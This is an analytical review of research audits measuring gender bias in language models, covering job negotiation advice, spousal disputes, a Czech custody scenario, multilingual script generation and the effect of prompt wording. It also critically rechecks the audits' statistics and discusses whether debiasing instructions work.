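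In the second part, four models ranked 25 employment terms by priority for candidates whose gender was apparent only from a name and pronouns. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. An odds ratio above 1 means that a term ranked higher for women:

| Term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
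| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. Some of the 14 may be a side effect of ranking, because moving parental leave up for women pushes other terms down. But equity and severance also tended to come up more for men in the open answers, where the models could mention any number of terms.

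Born and colleagues also had 500 American adults rate how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or carer. The more a term suggested a carer, the more the models favoured it for women (rank correlation 0.71). This is stronger evidence of a link between the advice and family roles than a researcher's own reading of the list would be.

The models may be predicting what women and men want on average, and Born and colleagues accept that women may value flexibility more. But they object to applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own preferences. A woman without children may bargain for benefits she can't use, and a man who is about to become a father may not think to ask for leave because the chatbot ranked it lower for him.

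### Who is right when a couple disagrees

Some audits ask a model to judge between two people instead of advising one of them. *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Levy, Adler and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models on 29 disputes between spouses. In one, a spouse insists that the other stay at home with the children, but the other wants the option to work. The model had to say who was right. The researchers used names to signal gender and ran each dispute with the names in both positions.

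They scored an answer −1 if the model chose the spouse named first and +1 if it chose the other. If S is the average score, the bias towards women is:

B = S(man first, woman second) − S(woman first, man second)

On average, the models sided with the woman in about 67% of disputes over childcare, 66% over chores and 59% over money. These shares equal (B + 2)/4, where the score B runs from −2 to 2 and averaged 0.671 for childcare. A model that always picked the second person would score 1 − 1 = 0, so a preference for one position cancels out.

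All 13 models favoured women, but by very different amounts. The share was 82% for text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, 60% for GPT-4o and 55% for the largest version of Llama 2.

Levy and colleagues suggest that the models treat relationships in general as a female domain. These results may therefore not come from a stereotype of mothers as carers. The preference for women was strongest in disputes about friends (71%), which have little to do with motherhood. Supporting a wife who wants to work also goes against the traditional role. The models tended to side with whoever held the traditionally female position in a dispute, even if that person had a man's name.

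More recent work finds a similar preference outside marriage. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) varies the gender of each person in posts about personal conflicts, such as a partner leaving dried-up contact lenses around the home. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) reports that models explain the same misconduct differently depending on the person's gender.

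### Adam and Eve in a Czech custody case

Czech law on the care of children after divorce is gender-neutral, so a custody case has a clearer baseline than a quarrel about friends. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) wrote a realistic divorce case and prompted four models to apply Czech law and give the percentage of time the children should spend with each parent.

In the first version of the case, Adam and Eve live in Brno with a daughter born in 2013 and a son born in 2016. Eve took parental leave with both children and returned to full-time work in 2019, while Adam worked throughout. He is 42 and earns 59,000 crowns a month after tax, and she is 39 and earns 55,000. In the second version, the parents are called Parent1, who has Adam's age, income and history, and Parent2, who has Eve's.

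The researchers then gave one parent one of nine risk factors, ranging from treated depression to repeatedly bruising the children. Each model received 720 prompts, 20 for each combination of the two versions, two parents and nine factors. Of the 2,880 answers, 2,494 contained a usable percentage.

The neutral version helps to separate the names from the circumstances:

name effect = (Eve − Adam) − (Parent2 − Parent1)

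Each term is the average share of time for the parent with the risk factor. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the largest differences:

| Risk factor | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Name effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, treated | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% | +1 |
| Heroin use | 19.4% | 5.3% | 19.4% | 10.0% | −5 |
| Heavy drinking | 27.5% | 30.0% | 29.3% | 30.0% | +2 |
| Secret debts | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.0% | 50.0% | −1 |
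| Gaming most of the night | 35.8% | 44.2% | 38.4% | 40.5% | +6 |
| Physical harm to the children | 8.2% | 66.6% | 3.2% | 2.9% | +59 |
| Physical harm to the other parent | 27.3% | 67.9% | 29.2% | 30.0% | +40 |
| Controlling the children's contacts | 34.5% | 60.0% | 37.2% | 38.4% | +24 |
| Moving the children to Prague without consent | 29.1% | 70.0% | 34.4% | 65.0% | +10 |

The last row shows why the neutral version matters. Eve gets 40.9 points more when she moves the children to Prague than Adam gets when he does. In the neutral version, Parent2 also gets 30.6 points more than Parent1, so the names account for only about 10 points of the gap. For violence against the other parent, the gap is 40.6 points with names and 0.8 without, so the names account for almost all of it.

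The name effect, averaged over all nine factors, is about 15 points for Haiku, 5 for GPT-5 nano, 5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and zero for Llama 3.3. According to the paper, Eve's average rose above the neutral baseline in every model, but in Llama it was slightly below it (40.7% against 41.6%). On relocation, Gemini's gap was 40.8 points with names and 22.6 without.

### How far the neutral version is neutral

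Parent2 took parental leave twice and earns less, so a model may well treat this parent as the mother, as Harašta and colleagues acknowledge. If Haiku did so, some of the 30.6-point gap is also due to gender, and 10 points is too low an estimate for relocation. But a court might also give weight to who cared for the children when they were small. A version in which Adam took the leave would help separate the two explanations. Swapping the order would also help, because Adam or Parent1 always comes first.

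Harašta and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe their results as preliminary. Their published averages and spreads allow a rough check, assuming about 17 usable answers in each group. Haiku's name effect on relocation has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17 points, and Gemini's effect is about 18 points, with an interval of 1 to 36. For violence against the other parent, Haiku's gap is far too large to be due to chance. These figures all come from one invented family, and another case could give different results.

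Haiku gives 68% of the children's time to a mother who hits her partner, 44% to one who plays computer games at night, and 30% to one who drinks heavily. This is a bigger puzzle, because a belief that children belong with their mother should help all three, and it's hard to see why it would help the violent mother most.

The format of the answers may explain this. The prompt calls for a percentage for "each parent" but doesn't specify the order. Suppose Haiku answered 70:30, meaning 70% for Adam, and the program that read the answers assigned the first number to the parent with the risk factor. A violent Eve would then get 70% instead of 30%. The results would still be right when Adam has the risk factor, because his number comes first.

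Several of Haiku's figures would fit such a mix-up. The figure for a violent Eve is 67.9%, close to the 70.0% left when Parent2's 30.0% is subtracted from 100%. For controlling behaviour, Eve's figure is 60.0%, and the same subtraction for Parent2's 38.4% gives 61.6%. Subtracting Eve's and Parent2's relocation figures from 100% would give 30.0% and 35.0%, almost the same as Adam's 29.1% and Parent1's 34.4%, so the relocation gap would nearly disappear both with and without names.

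The spread of the answers also suggests that some were read backwards. When Eve harms the children, Haiku's average of 66.6% has a standard deviation of 34 points, so the answers can't have clustered around two thirds. A mixture with 72% of the answers at 88% and the rest at 12% would give about the same average and spread, and since 88 and 12 add up to 100, they could be the same split read in opposite directions. GPT-5 nano gave Eve an average of 5.5% for the same factor, with a standard deviation of 22.35. Twenty answers would produce exactly these figures if 18 were 0%, one was 10% and one was 100%. It seems more likely that one answer was read backwards than that the model gave an abusive mother all of the children's time.

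This is only a possibility. The mistake would have to affect nearly every answer about a violent Eve but none about a violent Parent2 or a heavy-drinking Eve, and nothing in the prompts explains why it would. Harašta and colleagues generally did not keep the raw text of successful answers, so the published data can't show whether it happened. Repeating the test with a fixed answer format, such as "Adam: x%, Eve: y%", would probably settle the question.

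A smaller preference for Eve might remain after the correction. If Haiku's figures for Eve were reversed, the name effect would fall from 40 points to 4 for violence against the other parent and from 24 to 4 for controlling behaviour. GPT-5 nano and Llama also have small name effects for controlling behaviour, of 5 and 3 points. A preference of a few points is therefore more credible than the large figures for Haiku, but even that is tentative without significance tests.

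### What the stereotype costs fathers

The assumption that mothers are natural carers can hurt fathers in custody disputes, even if it sounds like a compliment to women, because custody divides a fixed amount of time. If a mother gets ten more percentage points of custody time, the father loses about 36 days a year with his children. When a model assumes that the mother is the better carer, the father has to overcome that assumption before the facts of the case can help him. The assumption can also harm children if it makes a model more lenient towards a mother who hurts them.

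A chatbot might instead be predicting what courts do. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024, while the share in which both parents received custody rose from 5.2% to 27.4%. A model trained mostly on older cases would predict too little custody for fathers today. Even an accurate forecast would have to be based on this family's circumstances, which are the same whether the parent is called Adam or Parent1.

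Scimex's *AI reveals gender bias in family courts* describes a University of New South Wales analysis of more than 2,500 Australian custody and parenting judgments from 2001 to 2021, which found that human judges' rulings also reflected gender stereotypes about parents. A father in court can usually put his case to the judge or appeal, but he may never get that far if a chatbot tells him to expect a third of the children's time and he decides that asking for half is pointless. Harašta and colleagues chose their scenario because people without a lawyer increasingly turn to chatbots and may form their expectations from the answers, but they didn't test how anyone responded to them.

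The same stereotype can also work against a mother who doesn't fit it. Haiku gave Eve 5.3% of the children's time when she was the parent who injected heroin, and gave Adam 19.4% when he was, although about two thirds of that gap remained when the parents had no names.

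## How prompt wording changes the result

When Sarıkaya and Yılmaz asked ChatGPT how women and men divide tasks, it answered in neutral language. Gendered details appeared only when they asked for stories. Kazemi and colleagues measured this contrast using the same roles across eight models, five languages and four countries. In other audits, researchers have kept the format fixed and changed an adjective, a pronoun or an instruction.

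### From a question to a script

The audit starts with a survey of 695 adults, whom Kazemi and colleagues recruited through Facebook adverts: 260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. Each person said who most often performs 12 jobs and 10 domestic activities in their country, from engineering to shopping for groceries. The answers ran from "almost always done by men" (−2) through "equally" (0) to "almost always done by women" (+2), and were averaged to give each role a score for each country. Some scores differed a lot between countries. For example, American respondents saw secretaries as mostly women, while Indian respondents saw them as mostly men.

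The models answered the same question in a sentence or two, and GPT-4o-mini placed each answer on the scale. For the open generation, they wrote scripts for videos, podcasts, films and images about a person in the role. A male protagonist scored −2, a female one +2, and a script about a group or a person of unstated gender 0. To express an average score s as a percentage of men, the paper uses

men = (2 − s) / 4 × 100

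For scripts, the percentage is the share with a male protagonist plus half the share whose protagonist has no clear gender. For direct answers, it is calculated by assuming that the five options are evenly spaced, so "most often men" means 75% men, though someone who gives that answer might have 60% or 90% in mind. The assumption matters because just over half of the models' direct answers were "most often" men or women. Kazemi and colleagues say that the percentages show a direction, not exact values. As a check, they scored "most often" the same as "almost always", which gives questions and scripts the same three possible scores. The average shift toward men then shrank from 0.72 to 0.54 points on the scale, and its statistical significance became borderline (p = 0.053 in the stricter of two tests).

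The direct answers matched people's impressions well. For the five general-purpose models, which included GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout, the correlation with the survey averaged 0.81. In the scripts, the correlation fell by about 0.23 across all eight models, and many roles shifted toward men. The average share of men for the general-purpose models rose from 44% in direct answers to 66% in scripts, and the share for cooks rose from 16% to 79%.

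The figure for cooks needs a small correction, because the Yoruba translation confused "cook" with "police officer". Yoruba accounts for about an eighth of these models' scripts. Even if every Yoruba "cook" was a man, the figure without the Yoruba scripts would still be about 76%. The meaning of "cook" may matter more than this error, since a survey respondent could picture someone cooking for a family, while a film script about a cook would probably be set in a restaurant kitchen.

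The results for single roles are more varied than the averages suggest. These percentages apply the formula to the published scores for all eight models, so the figures for cooks differ slightly from those above:

| Role | Men in direct answers | Men in scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Primary teacher | 7% | 38% |
| Shopping for groceries | 11% | 50% |
| Hairdresser | 16% | 38% |
| Playing with children | 17% | 63% |
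| Cook | 21% | 74% |
| Waiter or bartender | 64% | 85% |
| Medical doctor | 70% | 58% |
| Engineer | 82% | 76% |
| Legislator | 86% | 67% |

Men's share rose in 15 of the 22 roles and fell in seven. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the seven declines to a lack of room to rise, since men's share in these roles was already close to its maximum in the direct answers. That could explain why the share of men among legislators didn't rise, but not why it fell by 19 points, and the share among doctors had plenty of room to rise. The scripts seem to combine a general shift toward men with a pull toward the middle.

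A shift toward men can also go against the stereotype. A script about a father who does the shopping and plays with his children has one fewer woman than one about a mother, but it contradicts the belief that this is women's work. Whether it counts as bias depends on whether the concern is how often women appear or what women and men are shown doing.

One difference between the two formats is that a direct question makes it obvious that gender is the topic. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) varied this while keeping the scenarios the same. For most models, changes in framing, such as making gender salient, altered the preferred pronoun in roughly half of the test cases, often from "he" to "they". Llama 3.1 8B was much less sensitive to framing than the others, yet it had one of the largest shifts toward men in the audit by Kazemi and colleagues, so making gender obvious is unlikely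 to be the whole explanation.

### The same request in five languages

Most of the shift toward men came from scripts in three languages:

| Characters and language | Men in direct answers | Men in scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Indian, in Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Nigerian, in Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Kenyan, in Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Nigerian, in Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| American, in English | 41.1% | 51.3% |
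| Kenyan, in English | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Nigerian, in English | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| Indian, in English | 46.6% | 51.3% |

The shifts in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The other five did not, although the American one came close. The shift in Hausa was about as large as in English scripts about Nigerians. The most lopsided scripts were not in English, so an English-only audit would have missed them.

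The script figures in the four English rows agree to a tenth of a percentage point, which is unlikely if each came from a separate set of 5,500 scripts. The analysis may have used one pool of English scripts for all four countries. In that case, the differences between the English rows come entirely from the direct answers. The table's last column averages 59%, which also doesn't fit the 66% average very well. The 66% average may give more weight to the local languages or leave out scripts with no clear gender.

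Kazemi and colleagues think the models picked up the male skew from films and television, where about 75% of characters are men. Indian and Nigerian films probably make up much of the Hindi and Yoruba dialogue that the models learned from. This is plausible, but the audit didn't examine any training data, and the wording of the prompts could also explain the skew.

The word for "person" in the printed Hindi example, *vyakti*, is a masculine noun and the verb agrees with it, so a request with a neutral meaning is grammatically masculine. The Hindi scripts had the most men. Yoruba and Swahili don't have separate words for "he" and "she", so a script can easily leave the protagonist's gender open, and the labeling program may then guess. The human annotators who checked its labels read English translations, in which a translator may already have written "he". The printed Hausa example is about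 "some Nigerians" working as doctors, which makes a story about a group more likely, and such stories score 0. Few scripts received that label overall, so this can only partly explain why Hausa looks different.

In the direct questions, only the name of the role was in Hindi or Yoruba, while the rest of the question and the answer options were in English. Both the format and the language of the prompts therefore changed, and the large shifts could come from either or both. Asking the direct question entirely in Hindi would separate the two effects.

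One of the eight models, the Swahili model UlizaLlama3, moved slightly toward women. It had received extra training on conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model adapted from the same base model, moved clearly toward men. The two differ in language as well as training text, but the contrast at least shows that a shift toward men isn't inevitable.

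### Arrogant surgeons and anxious doctors

A single adjective can matter as much as the choice of language. Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, published in *JAMA Network Open*, tested four models between December 2023 and January 2024. They wrote 100 versions of a request for a 100-word story by combining ten beginnings with ten endings, and sent each version five times for doctors, surgeons and nurses. The share of women, identified by "she" and "her", was:

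| Source | Doctors | Surgeons | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 36% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro | 68% | 64% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 79% | 59% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 80% | 98% |
| US workforce | 39% | 18% | 88% |

Women were above their workforce share in all 12 combinations. Menz and colleagues then added one of 36 descriptors before the job, such as "humble", "loud" or "senior", and collected another 43,200 answers. The share of women among nurses hardly changed, staying at or above 92% whatever the personality or seniority. For doctors and surgeons, some descriptors reversed the result. When the prompt described them as arrogant, impolite or unempathetic, fewer than 12% were women in every model, although 84% of GPT-4's doctors had been women without a descriptor.

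Prompts containing "incompetent", "angry" or "unimaginative" also produced mostly men. In all four models, women were more common when the descriptors suggested an agreeable, conscientious and open-minded person, and less common when they suggested a neurotic one. Descriptors of seniority, such as "chief", lowered the share of women among doctors in three models and among surgeons in two.

Menz and colleagues see long-standing stereotypes in these results, such as the ideas that anger is unacceptable in a woman and that senior surgeons are men. The seniority result fits this explanation well, but the competence result doesn't, because a traditional stereotype would make the incompetent surgeon a woman. Perhaps the models avoid unflattering portraits of women in these professions. That would look like respect in a single story, but across many stories it would mean that no flawed but interesting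 surgeon is a woman. The models also weren't copying measured personality differences. In earlier studies that Menz and colleagues cite, female doctors scored higher than male doctors on neuroticism and lower on openness.

Masoudian and colleagues found a similar preference in simple stories for children. They collected 148,082 stories from five models and added one, two or six attributes to most of the prompts. There were 28 attributes, including 12 that psychologists consider stereotypically masculine, such as assertiveness, 12 stereotypically feminine ones, such as empathy, and three kinds of ending. The table shows the gap between male and female words, where 0 is an even split:

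| Model | No attribute | One | Two | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | −0.06 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Masoudian and colleagues conclude that adding stereotyped attributes reduces the male skew whichever gender they are associated with, but in their breakdown, masculine attributes increased the skew in all five models. The average skew fell in the four larger models partly because feminine attributes lowered it by more than masculine ones raised it. For GPT-4o, these two effects average to a drop of about 0.05, so most of the 0.15 drop must come from something else, perhaps the story endings and the other attributes that belong to neither gender.

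Two attributes of the same type had a stronger effect than one, and a masculine and a feminine attribute roughly cancelled each other out. When all the attributes in a prompt were positive, every model except the smallest shifted its stories toward women, even if the attributes were masculine. When all were negative, masculine attributes clearly shifted the stories toward men. Masoudian and colleagues link this to the "women are wonderful" effect, the tendency to see women as a group more positively than men. The pattern resembles the results for arrogant and humble surgeons.

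These effects are averages across stories that vary widely. The direction of the change matched the psychologists' label in 60% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. An auditor who adds "caring" to a prompt can expect somewhat more female words across many stories, but can't reliably predict the result for any one story.

Including a personality in the prompt can change the wording even when the prompt fixes the person's gender. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models write 23,400 short texts, such as lesson plans and reports, in the voice of Indian professionals. They scored each sentence by whether its meaning was closer to a set of male-stereotyped or female-stereotyped phrases. Without a personality in the prompt, the texts leaned toward male stereotypes, and in five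 of the six models they leaned further in Hindi than in English. Manipulative and psychopathic personalities pushed the texts further toward male stereotypes, while emotional and open ones pushed them toward female stereotypes. These changes were larger in English.

A text's score comes from its most lopsided sentence, so it reveals little about the rest. The comparison between languages is also uncertain. Three annotators compared texts written with and without a personality, and judged the one with a personality more stereotyped in 72% of the 50 Hindi pairs and 66% of the 50 English pairs. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the claim that the effect is stronger in English.

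### "He" and "she" in Italian

In Italian, many job titles and most articles reveal gender, so a gender-neutral prompt has to avoid them. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models*, Giachino, Rondina and colleagues (2025) adapted the pronoun test by Kotek and colleagues. They used three pairs of job titles that have the same form for women and men, and left out the articles. In a typical prompt, manager and assistant talked on the phone because "she" was late for the morning shift, and the model had to say who was late. The researchers collected 3,600 answers from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using five sentences, both pronouns, both orders of the jobs and 30 repeats.

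This is how often the models gave the senior job as the answer:

| Senior and junior job | Gemini, "he" | Gemini, "she" | GPT-4o mini, "he" | GPT-4o mini, "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, assistant | 69% | 0% | 94% | 3% |
| Principal, teacher | 36% | 0% | 32% | 7% |
| Chef, sous chef | 54% | 7% | 62% | 11% |

The models almost never took "she" to be the manager, the principal or the chef. The results for "he" were less consistent, since both models usually took "he" to be the teacher and not the principal. The models therefore kept women out of the senior jobs more consistently than they put men in them.

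The order of the two jobs also had a large effect. *Analysis of the Impact of Language and Context in Prompts*, the thesis by Giachino on which the paper is based, reports that when the pronoun was "he", Gemini chose the manager 150 times out of 150 if the manager was named first, but only 57 times out of 150 if the assistant was. The effect was reversed for the principal and the teacher, with Gemini choosing the principal 19 times when named first and 90 times when named second. With "she", Gemini never chose the manager or the principal in either order. An audit that used only one order could therefore have reported very different results for "he" depending on the order it used, but the result for "she" would have been the same.

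Giachino reads the figures differently and reports perfect polarisation when the manager comes second. This result comes from dividing by the number of answers that named the second job instead of the number of prompts with that order. Each count of 150 is also based on only five sentences, so different sentences might change the results.

The study shows that the pattern from English pronoun tests also appears in Italian, in two models from 2024. As in those tests, the models had to pick someone. The prompt asked for a short answer to discourage evasive replies, and fewer than 2% of the answers avoided naming a job. The study can't show whether grammatical gender makes stereotypes stronger, because it has no English version for comparison and its job titles were chosen to have no grammatical gender. The sentences are also slightly unnatural, because an Italian speaker would normally include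 the articles and drop the pronoun.

### Telling the model to be fair

If one adjective can turn most of the surgeons into men, a clear instruction ought to be able to correct the balance. Kazemi and colleagues compared four versions of their script prompt on all eight models:

| Version | Added instruction | GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 0.45 |
| Balanced | Include diverse and balanced representation across genders | −0.22 |
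| Debias | Do not default to a male protagonist | −0.09 |
| Realism | Match the actual demographics of people who perform the role in that country | No reliable gain |

The balanced and debias versions moved the scripts toward women, but overcorrected in every model except UlizaLlama3. The realism version avoided this, but it changed the correlation by anywhere from -0.19 to +0.01, depending on the model. No instruction raised the correlation by more than 0.02 in any model, which is too small to be meaningful.

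The fall in the correlation from 0.45 to −0.22 is roughly what a request for balance should produce. The correlation shows whether the roles with the most women in the survey also have the most women in the scripts. If a model gave every role the same even split, there would be no such link, and with only 22 roles, a correlation of −0.22 can't be distinguished from zero. The failure is instead that the scripts ended up with too many women.

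The instruction may have failed because the model writes one script at a time, and a script with one protagonist can't be balanced between men and women. If the model has learned that the usual choice is a man, choosing a woman is a sensible way to follow the instruction, but it will make the same choice in the next script. The request for realism has a similar problem. When 60% of the people in a job are men, a man is the more realistic choice for each script, so 100% of the protagonists end up being men.

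The temperature setting makes this worse. Kazemi and colleagues used 0.3. A model that chooses "he" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 would choose it about 79% of the time at 0.3. A higher temperature might bring the scripts closer to the models' direct answers without any instruction, but the researchers didn't test this.

*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* tested prompts that stated the target mix of women and men for US occupations. With these prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B's output moved further from the target. Its distance from an even split rose from 0.31 to 0.41, and its distance from the real workforce rose from 0.13 to 0.23. Additional training reduced the distance from an even split to 0.05, but not the distance from the workforce.

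*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* tested a corrective method based on the models' own explanations. With GPT-4 Turbo, women became the majority in 68% of the 25 occupations and men in none. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 21 of the 25 occupations had exactly 12 women and 12 men. Choosing each gender by coin toss would have produced an even split in only about four occupations. Claude must have had some way to track the totals across the stories, which a model writing a single script lacks.

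Kazemi and colleagues also point out that they didn't test a placebo instruction, such as one to describe the weather. Any extra sentence can change a script, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with gender.

### What should the scripts match?

Correcting the scripts requires deciding what they should look like, which Kazemi and colleagues leave open. A model that matched their survey would reproduce the arrangements people see around them now, including ones they may be trying to change, while one that always aimed for balance would impose its developers' values on countries that had no say in them. They think the people who deploy the models, policymakers and the affected communities should decide.

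Menz and colleagues likewise decline to set a target for doctors and nurses, but they want models to be fair and inclusive, and they note that developers could calibrate them either to present reality or to a fairer future. They worry about young people's ambitions. If a story is meant to interest a boy in nursing, it should arguably include more male nurses because 88% of American nurses are women. They also suggest avoiding the problem, for example by using names without specifying a gender or by letting the user choose the gender in a field.

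Adding more women to a model's writing may not be enough to reduce stereotyping. *More of the Same* (2025) compared how models describe women and men in the same occupations and found that the descriptions perpetuate stereotypes. The paper argues that adding women could be counterproductive if nobody corrects the descriptions, because it would spread more stereotyped portrayals.

The "realism" instruction asked for actual demographics, but the audit judged the result against a survey of people's impressions. In India, impressions and actual demographics agreed poorly across the 12 jobs, so a model that followed Indian labour statistics would have scored worse for it. The survey also sampled Facebook users, who tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than their compatriots.

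The best target, like other baselines, depends on what the text is for. A general-purpose chatbot has that information only if the prompt includes it, so a single default will be wrong for some users.

### Too many women or too many men?

Spillner, Chen and colleagues, and Menz and colleagues all found more women in stories about work than in the workforce, while Kazemi and colleagues found men overrepresented. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge this disagreement and attribute it to their prompts, which specify a role, a nationality and a language, and to differences between identifying gender by names and by pronouns. They didn't test this explanation, which would have required running the other audits' prompts on their models or scoring the same texts both ways. Parts of it can be checked against their published figures.

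Language explains much of the difference between the audits. Those that found too many women used English, and the English scripts had about as many male protagonists as female ones. The heavily male scripts were in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili, which the other audits didn't test. Nationality seems to matter much less, although the identical percentages for the four countries make this hard to judge.

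The baseline explains some of the rest. Ten of the 22 roles are domestic activities, and the list also includes hairdressers and primary teachers. The models' direct answers about these roles averaged well under 50% men, so scripts with an even split count as a shift toward men. Menz and colleagues instead used the workforce as their standard, by which an even split of doctors overrepresents women by 11 points.

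Other audits found that doctors, engineers and legislators had switched from mostly men to mostly women in chatbot writing. Here, all three professions had more women in scripts than in direct answers, but they were still mostly men. In the GPT-4 stories that Menz and colleagues collected, 84% of the doctors were women, compared with 42% in these scripts when texts with no clear gender count as half.

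An audit's results may also depend on how it identifies gender. Chen and colleagues asked for the main character's full name, so a program could infer a gender in almost every story. The prompts for the scripts did not ask for one, and when two people checked 160 scripts, they agreed on a specific gender in only 71. Counting the others as halfway between male and female pulls every average toward 50%, which would understate any surplus of women or men.

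The studies also don't divide neatly into those that find too many women and those that find too many men. Kazemi and colleagues cite van der Linden and colleagues once as an example of too many women and later as consistent with the male skew in their own results. Both descriptions have some basis, since van der Linden and colleagues found that women were overrepresented on average and men were overrepresented in jobs such as truck driving. But all four models in that study made most chefs women, while the cooks in the scripts were mostly men.

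Audits can disagree sharply even when they study the same job in the same language. Menz and colleagues found that 50% of the doctors GPT-3.5 wrote about were women, while Spillner found 97%. Menz and colleagues gave 100 varied prompts to the June 2023 version of the model, whereas Spillner gave the November version a single prompt, which told it that it was a short-story writer. Nobody has run both sets of prompts on both versions, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI's update or the prompt wording accounts for most of the difference.

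## Where the patterns come from and whether they affect people

When a prompt says nothing about gender, any gender pattern in the answers must come from the model. Researchers usually attribute it to the text the model learned from and to later training that changed how the model uses what it learned. They have tested only parts of this explanation, because most auditors can see a model's answers but not its training data.

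### What a model can learn from text

In initial training, a program has the model predict the next token of real text, then adjusts the model so that the token that actually followed becomes more probable. Suppose that in the training text, "The nurse said that" continues with "she" 80% of the time and with "he" 20% of the time. If the model gives "she" a probability of p, its average penalty is

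L(p) = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest at p = 0.8, so the model does best by reproducing the proportion in the text, whether that proportion comes from real hospitals or from novelists' habits.

*Do language models have an issue with gender?* (Hafner, 2025) describes the same process for sentences that begin "women are". Training data includes feminist blogs and corporate diversity statements, but also men's-rights forums and celebrity gossip, so a model can learn that a sexist ending is likely. Hafner, of the Oxford Internet Institute, regards this as part of the core mechanism by which models learn to write.

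Copying from the training text explains why models reproduce a pattern, but not why they exaggerate it. A model that had learned that 80% of nurses are women should still write about a male nurse in one story out of five, yet several audited models made every nurse a woman. Low temperature and preference training explain some of this, since both favour the most likely answer. The training text may also be more skewed than the workforce.

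Kazemi and colleagues attribute the many male protagonists in their scripts to film and television scripts in the training data. They inferred this from the resemblance between the two, and nobody has tested it by training the same model with and without film scripts. Scripts from the Swahili model with extra training on maternal-health conversations shifted slightly toward women, but this is only weak evidence that the choice of training text matters.

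The gender patterns in the models' animal stories only partly match those in children's books. Before the study of animal stories, Walsh had examined 300 popular children's books, according to the University of Washington. Of the 13 most common animals, most were usually male, and frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time, but cats, ducks and birds leaned slightly female. The models' animals were also rarely female, as one would expect if the models had learned from such books. But 96% of their birds had no gender, and only 7% of their cats were female. If the models did learn about animals from books like these, something later changed how they assign gender.

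Later training is the only proposed cause that researchers have come close to testing. They compared versions of OLMo 3 7B from each stage of training. Women became more common in the model's stories about jobs after the base stage, but the base model already favoured women, so later training can't be the whole explanation for the pattern in these stories.

### What remains after the insults are gone

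Early language models answered "What is a woman?" with misogynistic stereotypes, according to Hafner, while modern ones refuse to answer. Developers have good reasons to suppress such text, including avoiding damage to their reputation when it causes outrage online. It is harder to tell whether training a model to avoid such text also changes what it associates with women and men, because a polite answer looks the same either way.

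Hafner and colleagues got around this by measuring how probable models found different endings to sentences about gender. They tested 16 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Mistral. For "The person that has testosterone is", the models strongly favoured "a man". Llama and Mistral models often gave "nonbinary" or "genderqueer" a lower probability than random words such as "windshield". They report that all 16 models had learned a binary concept of gender tied to biology, and that it was more ingrained in larger models.

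The models also linked transgender and gender-diverse people with mental illness more than with physical illness, across 110 illness-related terms. GPT-2 was more likely to continue with "post-traumatic stress", and less likely to continue with "coronavirus", after "the person who is genderqueer has" than after the same phrase about a man.

Hafner concludes that developers' fixes remain "surface-level". The GPT-2 example can't support this, because GPT-2 dates from before such fixes were common. Results for newer models are more relevant, but the best evidence would come from comparing the same model before and after a fix. The experiments also concern how models define a man or a woman, so they only indirectly support the idea that stereotypes about jobs and parents survive later training too.

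*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers jobs and school subjects, among other topics. It first describes tests that GPT-4 passed. When a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

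They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with groups. A chatbot has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers gave each model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels after each. For girls, boys and school subjects, the score is

bias = (share of the girl's words that are humanities) + (share of the boy's words that are sciences) − 1

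In one printed answer, GPT-4 assigned "girl" five humanities words, such as "literature" and "music", and two science words, "biology" and "chemistry". It assigned "boy" five science words, plus "philosophy" and "history". The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect split. Bai and colleagues describe GPT-4 as 250% more likely to associate science with boys, but five science words are 150% more than two.

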